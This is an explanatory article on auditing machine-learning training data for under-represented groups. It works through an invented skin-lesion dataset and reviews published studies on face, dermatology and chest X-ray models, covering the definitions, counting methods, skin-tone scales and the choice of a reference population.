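# How to check training data for under-represented groups with counts, distribution comparisons and exemplars

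## What under-representation means and how an audit proceeds

Machine-learning models often make more mistakes on kinds of people or cases that are rare in their training data. A group is under-represented when a dataset has too few examples of it for the dataset's purpose. An audit of training data looks for these shortages. It can be done before the model is finished, because it requires only the data and some knowledge of the people the model will be used on.

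Saying that a group has "too few" examples implies a comparison, and much of the confusion about under-representation arises because people use different standards. People who call a dataset representative may mean that it mirrors a population, that every group has enough examples to learn from, or that all the groups are the same size. A dataset can have any one of these properties without the others.

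### The terms and a worked example

The numbers from here on come from an invented example, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose a hospital group has collected 20,000 photographs of skin lesions to train a model that tells malignant lesions from harmless ones. Of these photographs, 4,000 show malignant lesions. Dark skin appears in 800 of the 20,000, or 4%. Of those 800, 40 show malignant lesions, and 6 of the 40 come from patients over 60. In the clinic where doctors will use the model, 20% of patients have dark skin.

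The dataset is the whole collection, including any part the developers set aside for testing. A subgroup is a part of the data or the population defined by one or more attributes, such as photographs of dark skin or, more narrowly, malignant lesions on dark skin in patients over 60. A subgroup's group share is the fraction of a dataset or population that belongs to it.

The reference population consists of the people or cases with which the auditor compares the dataset, usually those on whom doctors or other users will run the model. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, separate the "development population" behind the data from the "use population" and point out that the two may differ. For example, data that represent Boston well may poorly represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. In the skin example, the reference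 population is the clinic's patients, and the group share of dark skin is 4% in the dataset and 20% in the reference population. Without the 20% figure, the auditor could say little about whether dark skin is under-represented. As the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

A marginal distribution describes how one attribute is spread by itself, such as 4% dark skin and 96% lighter skin, or 20% malignant and 80% benign. A joint distribution describes how several attributes are spread in combination. If skin tone and malignancy were unrelated in the example, 4% of the 4,000 malignant photographs, or 160, would show dark skin. The actual number is 40, which can't be worked out from the two marginal distributions. Matching a sample to a population one attribute at a time can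 therefore leave some combinations under-represented. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical dataset with an even spread of ages, in which pregnant patients over 40 may still be scarce.

The gap between 40 and 160 does not prove that anyone collected the photographs badly, because melanoma is far rarer in people with dark skin. *Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues, 2025) cites rates of 0.9 per 100,000 for darker-skinned people and 22 for lighter-skinned people. To judge whether 40 is out of proportion, the auditor would need the joint distribution of skin tone and malignancy at the clinic, which has so far supplied only a marginal figure.

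Photographs are harder to audit than tables of patient records because lighting, lesion shape and often skin tone are visible in the image but not recorded in any column. A trained neural network can turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. Auditors can then compare collections of images by their embeddings, even when nobody has labelled the images.

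### Three meanings of "representative"

The word "representative" was ambiguous long before machine learning. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace its technical use to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that surveyors could study part of a population instead of all of it. Some members thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer replied that a well-designed sample could be an "approximate miniature" of the population, with its variety and extremes as well as its averages. Chasalow and Levy observe that no miniature can match the population in every respect, partly because it would also have to match on every combination of attributes.

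In 1934 Jerzy Neyman shifted the term "representative" from the sample to the sampling method. By his definition, a surveyor may deliberately oversample a small group if they know each person's chance of selection and weight the answers to compensate. A representative method can therefore produce a sample whose proportions differ from the population's. George Gallup later gave the word a political connotation by presenting opinion polls to Americans as a voice for the common man, although according to one historian the early polls reached too few African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes. Chasalow and Levy conclude that anyone who calls something "representative" usually has to specify of whom and in what respect.

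Neyman's weights can correct the group shares in the skin dataset, but they don't give the model any more variety to learn from. If each photograph of dark skin counts five times and each of the others about 0.83 times, the weighted shares match the clinic's, but the collection still contains only 40 malignant lesions on dark skin.

For an audit, three meanings matter.

The first is a match of shares. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the distance between a list of target shares and a list of the dataset's shares; the smaller the distance, the more representative the dataset. In the paper's example, the target is 30% male and 70% young, and the dataset is 25% male and 60% young. Adding up the absolute differences gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. For the share of dark skin in the invented dataset, the distance is 0.20 −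 0.04 = 0.16.

The second meaning is coverage. A subgroup is covered if the dataset contains at least a minimum number of its examples, whatever their share of the total. The auditor chooses this minimum to suit the application. Shahbazi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of around 30, but they borrow it from elementary statistics, and it has no special authority for image models.

The third meaning is equal numbers. Exact equality is rare in practice, so Shahbazi and colleagues describe a "representation rate", under which the smaller of any two groups must be at least some fraction τ of the larger. If τ is 0.8, a table of 1,000 men and women in which women are the smaller group must have at least 445 records of women, whereas a coverage requirement of 100 would need only 100.

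Three small datasets for the clinic where 20% of patients have dark skin show that a group can be under-represented in one sense but not another. The minimum for coverage is 100 photographs of each group.

| Dataset | Lighter skin | Dark skin | Matches the clinic's shares | Covers both groups | Has equal numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 320 | 80 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 850 | 150 | No (15% dark skin) | Yes | No |
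| C | 80 | 80 | No (50% dark skin) | No | Yes |

More data would fix some of these failures. A sample with the clinic's shares covers both groups once it reaches 500 photographs, because a fifth of 500 is 100. But no amount of data will make a sample match both the clinic's shares and equal numbers, since the first requires 20% dark skin and the second 50%. Shahbazi and colleagues regard the representation rate as the stronger guarantee against later problems, though harder to achieve. That is reasonable for a table of 1,000 records, but two groups can be equal and both too small, as in Dataset C.

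The full collection of 20,000 photographs resembles dataset B. It has 800 photographs of dark skin, well above a minimum of 100, but their share of the collection is a fifth of what it should be. Only 40 of them show malignant lesions, so that subgroup falls below the minimum.

Which meaning to use depends on the purpose. Matching the population's shares suits someone who wants averages that hold for the whole population. People often prefer coverage when fairness is among the aims, according to *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022). Equal numbers are useful when the target population is unknown and the researcher still wants to compare groups, as Borza and colleagues note. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Sixty-six appealed to coverage and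 only 15 to a miniature of the population (a paper could do both), while 10 called their data representative without giving a reason. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list one further meaning, a single typical item that stands for its group, which is the idea behind the exemplars that auditors show to human reviewers.

### Too little data, or the wrong mix

Two datasets can have equally few examples of a group for different reasons. Suppose one developer collects 200 photographs that match the clinic's mix of skin tones, and 40 of them show dark skin. Another developer takes 1,000 photographs from a source where 4% show dark skin, which also gives 40. The first dataset has too few photographs of every group, while in the second the proportion showing dark skin is too low.

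Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, give the two problems separate names and definitions. Both definitions start from a gap D, the difference between two groups in some measure of a model's performance, such as its rate of false alarms. Sample size bias is the part of the gap that comes from having only *m* training examples when every group appears in its true proportion:

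SSB(*m*) = D(*m* examples) − D(unlimited examples).

Under-representation bias holds the total number of examples fixed and changes the proportions:

URB = D(the dataset's proportions) − D(the population's proportions).

In both formulas, D stands for the typical prediction over many training sets of the same kind, so the result does not depend on one lucky or unlucky draw.

Zhioua and Binkytė trained simple classifiers on three well-known tables of personal records, 30 times for each setting. Sample size bias was large for very small training sets and shrank as they grew. For under-representation bias, they kept the training set at 1,000 records and varied the share of the protected group. The bias generally grew as that share moved away from the population's, and it was greatest when the share was below 2% or above 98%. The results depended heavily on the measure, since gaps in false alarms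 and in correctly detected cases shifted while the gap in the overall error rate stayed nearly flat, even in very unbalanced sets. These were small tabular problems, so the percentages may not apply to photographs.

The definitions concern the behaviour of trained models, which an auditor does not yet have. The auditor can see the conditions that lead to each bias, and these point to different remedies. Developers need more data of every kind if the total is too small, and more from particular groups if the mix is wrong. The skin dataset has some of both problems. Suppose the developers kept the total at 20,000 but raised dark skin to the clinic's 20%, with the same pattern of age and disease within the group. They would have 4,000 photographs of dark skin, 200 of them malignant. Only 30 of the malignant ones would come from patients over 60, so that subgroup would still have few photographs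 even with the right mix.

Suresh and Guttag use "representation bias" for any case in which a model is trained on too few examples from some part of the population, even under perfect sampling. For example, a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a representative sample, but the model may still be less reliable for that group. Zhioua and Binkytė would instead call this sample size bias. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, similarly distinguish groups with too few people in the sample from groups whose sampled members are unrepresentative of the group.

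### The steps of an audit, and why to take them before training

The auditor first chooses the subgroups and the reference population, since a count means little without them. The auditor then counts the examples in each subgroup and compares the subgroup's share of the dataset with its share of the reference population. Many datasets lack the necessary labels (Alderman and colleagues report that health datasets record demographic attributes inadequately). In that case, the auditor has to estimate the shares, using either labels inferred by a classifier or a control set, which is a small set of examples whose groups are known. Comparing whole distributions, with a distance such as maximum mean discrepancy, can reveal differences that nobody thought to count. The auditor may then reduce the data to a few exemplars or to a coreset, a small and often weighted set of points that represents the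 whole dataset, so that a person can inspect it. Finally, the auditor judges whether each shortfall is likely to harm the model's performance.

If developers check the data before training, rather than training the model first and testing it on each group, they can still change what they collect. *Representation Matters* (2021) treats dataset design as part of the learning procedure. The results of the check also remain useful beyond any single model, because developers use one dataset for many models and tasks. Borza and colleagues point out that data which yield a fair classifier for one combination of model and task may yield an unfair one for another.

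A less obvious reason is that the test data usually come from the same collection and have the same gaps. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the 20,000 photographs for testing, they can expect about 160 of dark skin, 8 of them malignant, and perhaps one of those from a patient over 60. One error among those 8 changes the detection rate for dark skin by 12.5 percentage points, but missing all 8 would lower overall accuracy on the 4,000 test photographs by only 0.2 points. Chasalow and Levy point out that held-out data represent the original dataset, but not necessarily anyone outside it. Counting would have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the test.

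A check of the data cannot replace a test of the finished model on suitable patients. Morales-Forero and colleagues argue for measuring results by group as well, because a dataset that matches its source population's shares can still produce a model that does worse on darker skin. A large shortfall, on the other hand, may do little damage. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantaged group from the training data entirely in eight comparisons across seven datasets. The gap in correctly detected cases widened by a statistically significant amount in only two of the comparisons. Systematically wrong labels for the group, which counting examples would not detect, did more harm.

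## Documented failures in medical and image data

Most evidence that image-recognition systems work less well for some groups comes from tests of finished systems, which show who gets worse results but not why. A group's images may be scarce in the training data, but they may also be harder to read, have more wrong labels, or differ in some unrecorded way. To show that scarcity is the cause, a researcher has to train the same kind of model several times on datasets that differ only in their mix of groups. The clearest such experiments used chest X-rays.

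### Faces and photographs from the web

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that labelled a face in a photograph as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three services in *Gender Shades*, but first they examined the face datasets researchers used to evaluate such systems. LFW, a widely used dataset of celebrity faces, was 77.5% male and 83.5% White by an earlier estimate.

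Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type themselves in two newer collections, IJB-A and Adience. They used dermatologists' Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of the 500 public figures in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of the 2,194 people they could label in Adience. IJB-A contained only 22 women with darker skin (4.4%), so software that got a third of them wrong and everyone else right would have scored 98.5%.

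To build a more balanced test set, Buolamwini and Gebru gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Each of the four combinations of sex and skin type made up between 21% and 30% of the set. The table shows the percentage of each group that the services mislabelled.

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
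| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed people of many skin types. The services still mislabelled between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women in this group, while Microsoft's service made no mistakes on anyone else in it.

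None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the study can't show that a shortage of darker-skinned women in that data caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that often go with darker skin may have been rare in the training data, and that skin colour itself may not be responsible. The error rates are from April and May 2017, so they don't describe the services on sale now.

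Adience was 52% female, so a count of men and women would not have revealed a problem. Counting by skin type would have revealed the shortage of darker-skinned people in both collections, and darker women were about as rare as the separate shares of women and darker-skinned people would suggest. But neither count would have predicted the pattern of errors. Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, and its poor performance on darker women appeared only when Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender and skin type together.

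In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) directly examined ImageNet and Open Images, two public collections of labelled web photographs that developers often use to train image classifiers. They used web addresses and accompanying text to work out the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million photographs in Open Images. Over 32% of these came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. China accounted for 1% and India for 2%. In ImageNet, around 45% of the photographs they could place came from the United States, and the shares from China and India were similar to those in Open Images.

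Shankar and colleagues then tested existing classifiers trained on the two collections. Workers in Hyderabad, India, searched the web for pictures of subjects such as bridegrooms from their own communities. The ImageNet classifier tended to mistake these bridegrooms for chain mail. In a separate comparison across countries, the Open Images classifier recognised bridegrooms from the United States and Australia with consistently high confidence, but its confidence for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other categories, the country made little difference.

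Counting the photographs by country would have exposed the imbalance, at least among those with a known location. Counting the bridegrooms would not have revealed the problem, because the classifiers clearly had enough examples to learn what an American bridegroom looks like. An auditor would have needed to count photographs by country within each category, and to know which things look different from place to place, to find out which categories were at risk.

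Nobody retrained the classifiers on a different mix of countries, so, as with the face services, the link between the gap and the composition of the training data is plausible but unproven. The real gap may also be wider than measured. Shankar and colleagues gathered their test photographs partly with web searches and another classifier, which probably filtered out some of the pictures that classifiers most often get wrong.

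### Skin lesions

The invented skin dataset resembles a real one, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI). Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They assembled 656 photographs of lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. DDI has 208 photographs of light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II), 49 of which show malignant lesions, and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI), 48 of which show malignant lesions. The rest show skin of intermediate tone. As far as possible, the researchers paired each lesion on dark skin with one on light skin that had the same diagnosis and came from a patient of the same sex and similar age.

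They tested ModelDerm, DeepDerm and HAM 10000, a model named after its training set. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

| Model | AUC in earlier tests | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Common diseases only, light skin | Common diseases only, dark skin |
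| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

All three did far worse on DDI than in their earlier tests, and worse on dark skin than on light. At the developers' cut-offs, DeepDerm detected 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin but only 23% of those on dark skin. Part of this difference arose because DeepDerm flagged lesions of both kinds more often on light skin, including 62% of the benign ones, against 32% on dark skin. Its AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, was no better than guessing on dark skin.

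The pairing did not balance common and uncommon cancers. On light skin, 42 of the 49 malignant lesions were common cancers, but on dark skin only 16 of the 48 were, and the models had trained mostly on common ones. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap in AUC disappeared, while the other two models still did worse on dark skin. The results without uncommon diseases are imprecise because they depend on so few cancers. For example, the 95% confidence interval for ModelDerm's AUC on dark skin runs from 0.57 to 0.82.

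If the invented dataset had the same proportion of common cancers, only about 13 of its 40 malignant lesions on dark skin would be common types, and the rest would be various rare types. An auditor who counted skin tone and malignancy but not diagnosis would miss this.

A list of diagnoses would have shown that the models' training data lacked rare diseases. Skin tones could not be counted for DeepDerm because its data had no skin-type labels, as the team explained in an earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). Such labels are generally rare. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites a figure of 2.1% of images.

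Daneshjou and colleagues also tried to repair the two models whose weights they could access. They fine-tuned each model on 60% of DDI and tested it on held-out photographs, repeating this with 20 random splits of the data. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM 10000 model reached 0.74 and 0.77.

The gap closed, and because the researchers changed the training data, this is stronger evidence than a test of a finished model. But they changed several things at once. The new photographs added dark skin, rare diseases and reliable biopsy labels, and they came from the same clinics as the test photographs. To isolate the effect of skin tone, someone would have to fine-tune another copy of each model on the same number of DDI photographs showing only light skin, and compare the two copies.

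Developers often get labels by asking dermatologists to judge photographs by eye. Three dermatologists who did this for DDI had a combined AUC of 0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark skin. Labels made this way would contain more errors for dark skin, and counting photographs would not reveal them. An auditor could find these errors by comparing a sample of the labels with biopsy results, separately for each skin tone.

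### Changing the sex ratio of chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) ran a controlled experiment that could show whether gender imbalance in training data causes biased performance. They trained neural networks to detect 14 chest conditions in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women's images in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the total number of images fixed and the number of cases of each disease equal for both sexes. They repeated this with 20 random splits and tested every network on men and women separately.

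Networks trained only on images of men did worse on women than networks trained only on images of women, and vice versa. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A balanced set gave each sex about the same accuracy as a set made up entirely of that sex. Larrazabal and colleagues saw the same tendency with two other network designs and with CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford.

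Composition caused these differences, since it was the only thing the researchers changed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the share of women from the effect of their number, because with a fixed total both fall together. A count by sex would have revealed the 25% share, but it would have raised much less concern about the original NIH data, in which 43.5% of the images show women.

Some gaps persisted whatever the mix of men and women in the training data. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a network trained only on women could still do worse on women than on men. One proposed explanation is that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, which *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes as a difficulty for human radiologists too. If that is the cause, adding more women to the data would not fully solve the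 problem.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. Some patients appeared far more often than others, with up to 184 X-rays of one person in the NIH data and 89 in CheXpert, so the researchers used a single X-ray per patient, choosing one with the disease where possible. They trained networks on sets with 0%, 50% and 100% women, using ten splits of the data, and compared the results for the six conditions that both collections label.

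The sex ratio strongly affected the results for some diseases, as Larrazabal and colleagues had found, but it did not account for the whole gap. At every ratio, networks detected pneumothorax better in men when using the NIH data, but better in women when using CheXpert. Weng and colleagues then cut off the bottom two-fifths of every X-ray to remove the breasts, and the gap remained. They also tested pneumothorax detection across the two collections, training on one and testing on the other, with equal numbers of men and women. Large gaps between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever collection was used for training.

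This is good evidence against the anatomical explanation, because breast tissue should have a similar effect in both collections. It also weakens the link to sex imbalance but does not rule it out. Weng and colleagues suspect wrong labels, differences in image quality, or differences between the patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) points to a hidden subgroup, patients without a chest drain (the tube used to treat a pneumothorax). In both collections, the network was more likely to miss a pneumothorax in these patients.

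Counting men and women would have detected none of these problems. Counting patients as well as images would have shown that a handful of people dominated the data. To find the wrong labels, someone would have had to read some of the original reports. For instance, the labelling software could record "no change from previous" as a healthy result even if the previous X-ray showed disease.

*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (February 2026) varied the sex ratio in brain-imaging data for models that estimate how unusual a person's brain measurements are. Errors rose slightly when one sex outnumbered the other by four to one, and rose further at ten to one. They tended to be lower for the sex with more examples. The effect was statistically significant but small.

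### Unequal results from nearly balanced data

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how often a network reports that a patient with a disease is healthy. This error can be worse than naming the wrong disease, because the patient may get no treatment. The researchers trained networks on the NIH data, on CheXpert, on a Boston collection called MIMIC-CXR, and on all three combined (707,626 images). They did not change the mix of patients, so their results do not show what caused the gaps between patient groups.

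In the Boston data, the network missed disease more often in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. These groups range from 47.8% of the images (women) to 2.2% (people under 20), with Black patients at 18.6%, Medicaid patients at 9.0% and Hispanic patients at 6.4%. Asian patients, at 3.2%, were not among the groups with high rates of missed disease, and the smallest combinations of groups did not consistently get the worst results. Counting the images would have revealed the shortage of young patients but not the higher rate of missed disease in women.

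In the NIH data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease. The rate for people over 80 is unreliable because the test set contained so few of them. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illnesses its institutes are studying, so they may differ from patients at an ordinary hospital in ways that affect the result.

Two features of the data could produce these gaps without any shortage of images. Software extracted the disease labels from doctors' reports, and doctors are more likely to miss some diseases in women and Black patients. A network trained on such labels could learn the doctors' mistakes. Disease rates also differ between groups, and far fewer of the patients under 20 were ill. The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, which suggests that the networks were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy, not just less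 accurate on their X-rays.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that higher rates of missed disease are unfair to a group even if the disease is less common in it. That seems right as a judgement about harm, but it does not establish why the rates are higher. According to Weng and colleagues, other researchers responded that a study of such gaps must account for differences in age and disease between the groups.

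Before training, an auditor could have compared disease rates across groups by counting each diagnosis within each group. The doctors' mistakes would have been much harder to find, because finding them requires a source of truth other than the reports. Counts by race and insurance would have been incomplete, because the Boston hospital recorded this information only for patients in intensive care. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025), only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets report race or ethnicity.

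### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Some newer chest X-ray models learn from images and radiologists' reports on them, without separate disease labels, which might be expected to reduce the influence of wrong labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one such model, CheXzero, on five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

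On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, the model was about as accurate as three radiologists, or better, at detecting three conditions, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But its rate of missed disease varied more between groups than the radiologists' did. In the Boston data, the rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The collection has over 25,000 images of each of these groups, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

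The researchers also examined 48 findings in the Spanish data, many of which the model had no labelled examples of. The rates of missed findings for men and women differed by more than 5 points for 31 of the 48. Differences by age were larger, exceeding 20 points for 45 findings. Some of these figures come from small samples. For example, the largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, is based on 102 cases.

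Yang and colleagues did not retrain the model on a different mix of patients, so they too could not show that composition was the cause. They found that a simple classifier could use the model's embeddings to predict a patient's sex (AUC 0.92) and whether the patient was Black (AUC 0.78). The embeddings contain information about these groups even though the model received no demographic labels.

Skin models still do worse on dark skin as well. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a December 2025 review, combined results from earlier studies and found an average difference in AUC of 0.07. The review attributes this to imbalanced training data, which may well be the cause, but an average over finished models can't establish that. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports a gap of 0.10 in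 diagnostic accuracy between the lightest and darkest skin for SkinGPT-4, a model that discusses skin photographs with users. This figure comes from a dermatologist's ratings of the model's answers, so it is not directly comparable with a difference in AUC.

Good test data remain scarce. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, published in January 2026, tested skin apps on only 102 photographs, all from DDI. Training data have also changed little. According to *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a July 2026 review, mainstream models still depend heavily on HAM 10000 and the International Skin Imaging Collaboration archive, both of which have too few images of darker skin.

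Skin-image datasets can also lack certain diagnoses, a problem that more photographs of dark skin would not necessarily fix. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, reports that the best entry in a 2019 skin-image competition scored 82.0% on familiar kinds of images but 58.8% on a set closer to everyday practice. It did especially poorly on diagnoses that were missing from the training data. An auditor could have found those gaps before training by comparing the dataset's list of diagnoses with a clinic's records, without knowing anyone's skin tone.

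## Choosing the groups and the population to compare with

An audit can reveal a shortage only in the groups the auditor decides to check. For example, counting patients by sex, age and race would not single out patients without a chest drain, and the X-ray networks tended to miss collapsed lungs in those patients. The auditor also has to decide how finely to divide each attribute and which population to compare the data with, and any of these choices can change whether a group appears under-represented.

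### Which groups to check

*Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* (Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman, 2025) describes two ways to choose which groups to check. An auditor can use the characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex, ethnicity and age, or consult people who know the setting. Developers can't easily drop an inconvenient group from a legal list, but these lists weren't written for skin cancer, so a dermatologist would want to add the diagnosis and the part of the body. Melanoma in people with dark skin often appears on the palms or soles or under the nails, so a collection made up mainly of images of backs and arms could lack the most relevant cases even if it included many dark-skinned patients.

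For health data, Alderman and colleagues use the term "contextualised groups of interest" for groups whose members share attributes with known or suspected links to unequal health outcomes relevant to the model's intended use. Because a suspected link is enough, the auditor does not have to prove harm before checking a group. In the skin example, dark skin qualifies because earlier models performed worse on it. The attributes can also be non-demographic, such as a blood test result or the language a patient speaks.

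The number of possible groups grows quickly with each added attribute. With two sexes, four age bands, six skin types and two outcomes (malignant or benign), the skin dataset has 2 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 96 full combinations. If the auditor also includes groups that leave some attributes open, such as all women over 60, the total is 314. Some of these groups will look scarce by chance.

Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) faced a larger version of this problem when they planned audits of web text and images at Google. In *SoUnD Framework*, they consider checking every combination intractable and advise starting with general questions before moving to specific ones, with priority for age, gender, and race or ethnicity. This keeps the work manageable but could miss scarce combinations, so it makes sense to ask clinicians at the start for a few combinations that worry them, and to check those regardless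 of the broader counts. In the skin example, malignant lesions on dark skin would be an obvious choice.

Having too few examples of a listed group does not always do harm. Vethman and colleagues examined gender, age and education in a Dutch health study, using models that predict diabetes and heart disease. They found that a better spread of ages might narrow the gaps in performance, but the gaps by gender and education seemed unrelated to representation.

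### What race categories and skin-tone scales hide

Once the auditor has chosen an attribute, its categories can still hide a shortage. Suppose that 700 of the 800 photographs of dark skin show Fitzpatrick type V and 100 show type VI, the darkest, while 12% of the clinic's patients have type V skin and 8% have type VI.

| Skin type | Share of dataset | Share of clinic's patients | Dataset share divided by clinic share |
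| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 3.5% | 12% | 0.29 |
| VI | 0.5% | 8% | 0.06 |
| V and VI together | 4% | 20% | 0.20 |

The combined figure shows a shortage but greatly understates it for the darkest skin. Alderman and colleagues warn that small groups can disappear when someone labels them "other" or "mixed", or removes patients who don't fit the available categories.

Race categories are a poor substitute for skin tone. The US category "Asian" includes people of Chinese, Filipino and Indian descent, whose skin ranges from very light to very dark, so a dataset could have many Asian patients but very few with dark skin. The categories also differ between countries and change over time. Brazil's census has a category for brown or mixed-race people, *parda*, with no exact US equivalent. Until the US government revised its standard in 2024, it classed people of Middle Eastern descent as White.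 Díaz and colleagues conclude that auditors have to adapt social categories to each place.

Race can still be the better attribute for some problems. If doctors miss a disease more often in Black patients, the wrong labels result from how doctors treat people, and grouping by skin tone alone may not reveal them. Skin tone is more relevant to how a lesion looks in a photograph.

Thomas Fitzpatrick designed the scale that dermatologists know best. He introduced it in 1975 to help doctors choose a safe starting dose of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis, not to describe skin colour. He sorted white patients into four types by how easily they said they burned and tanned. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, came later. Critics object that two types are too few for all darker skin, and that dataset labellers usually assign a type from a photograph, although the original method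 depends on the patient's answers about sunburn.

Ellis Monk, a sociologist at Harvard, developed the ten-shade Monk scale, and Google released it in 2022. A labeller picks the shade closest to the person's skin, which avoids the questions about sunburn. The finer divisions help at the dark end, but people still have to judge them by eye. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann and colleagues (2023) found that labellers could match an expert's ratings fairly reliably, but that labellers from different regions of the world differed systematically. They recommend using several labellers from varied backgrounds for each image.

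Software can instead calculate a number from the pixels. The usual one is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* measures how yellow the colour is. An angle above 55° counts as very light and one below −30° as dark. Skin with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an angle of 45°, which falls in the "light" band. If a dimmer room lowers L* to 55 and leaves b* unchanged, the angle drops to 18° and the same skin counts as "tan". The calculation is consistent, but its result depends on the lighting in the photograph as well as the skin.

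These measures don't convert exactly, so the auditor should use the same one for the dataset and the reference population. If nurses at the clinic asked patients about sunburn while the developers rated photographs by eye, the difference in method could explain some of the gap between 20% and 4%.

### Census, clinic or disease population

The 20% figure describes the clinic's patients, but an auditor could also compare the skin dataset with everyone who lives in the region, or with the people who have the disease. If the region had a million residents and 10% of them had dark skin, the melanoma rates that Morales-Forero and colleagues cite would give 0.9 cases among those 100,000 people and 198 among the other 900,000. People with dark skin would therefore make up about 0.45% of cases.

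The right comparison for this last figure is the malignant part of the dataset, where 40 of 4,000 photographs (1%) show dark skin. For simplicity, the table treats every malignant lesion as melanoma.

| Reference population | Share with dark skin | Matching share in the dataset | Verdict on dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents of the region | 10% | 4% of all photographs | Under-represented, at 0.4 times its share |
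| The clinic's patients | 20% | 4% of all photographs | Under-represented, at 0.2 times its share |
| Residents with melanoma | 0.45% | 1% of malignant photographs | Over-represented, at 2.2 times its share |

The clinic's patients are the best reference for the dataset as a whole, because doctors will run the model on everyone who comes in with a suspicious lesion, and most of those lesions are harmless. The census would be better if the hospital planned to screen the whole region.

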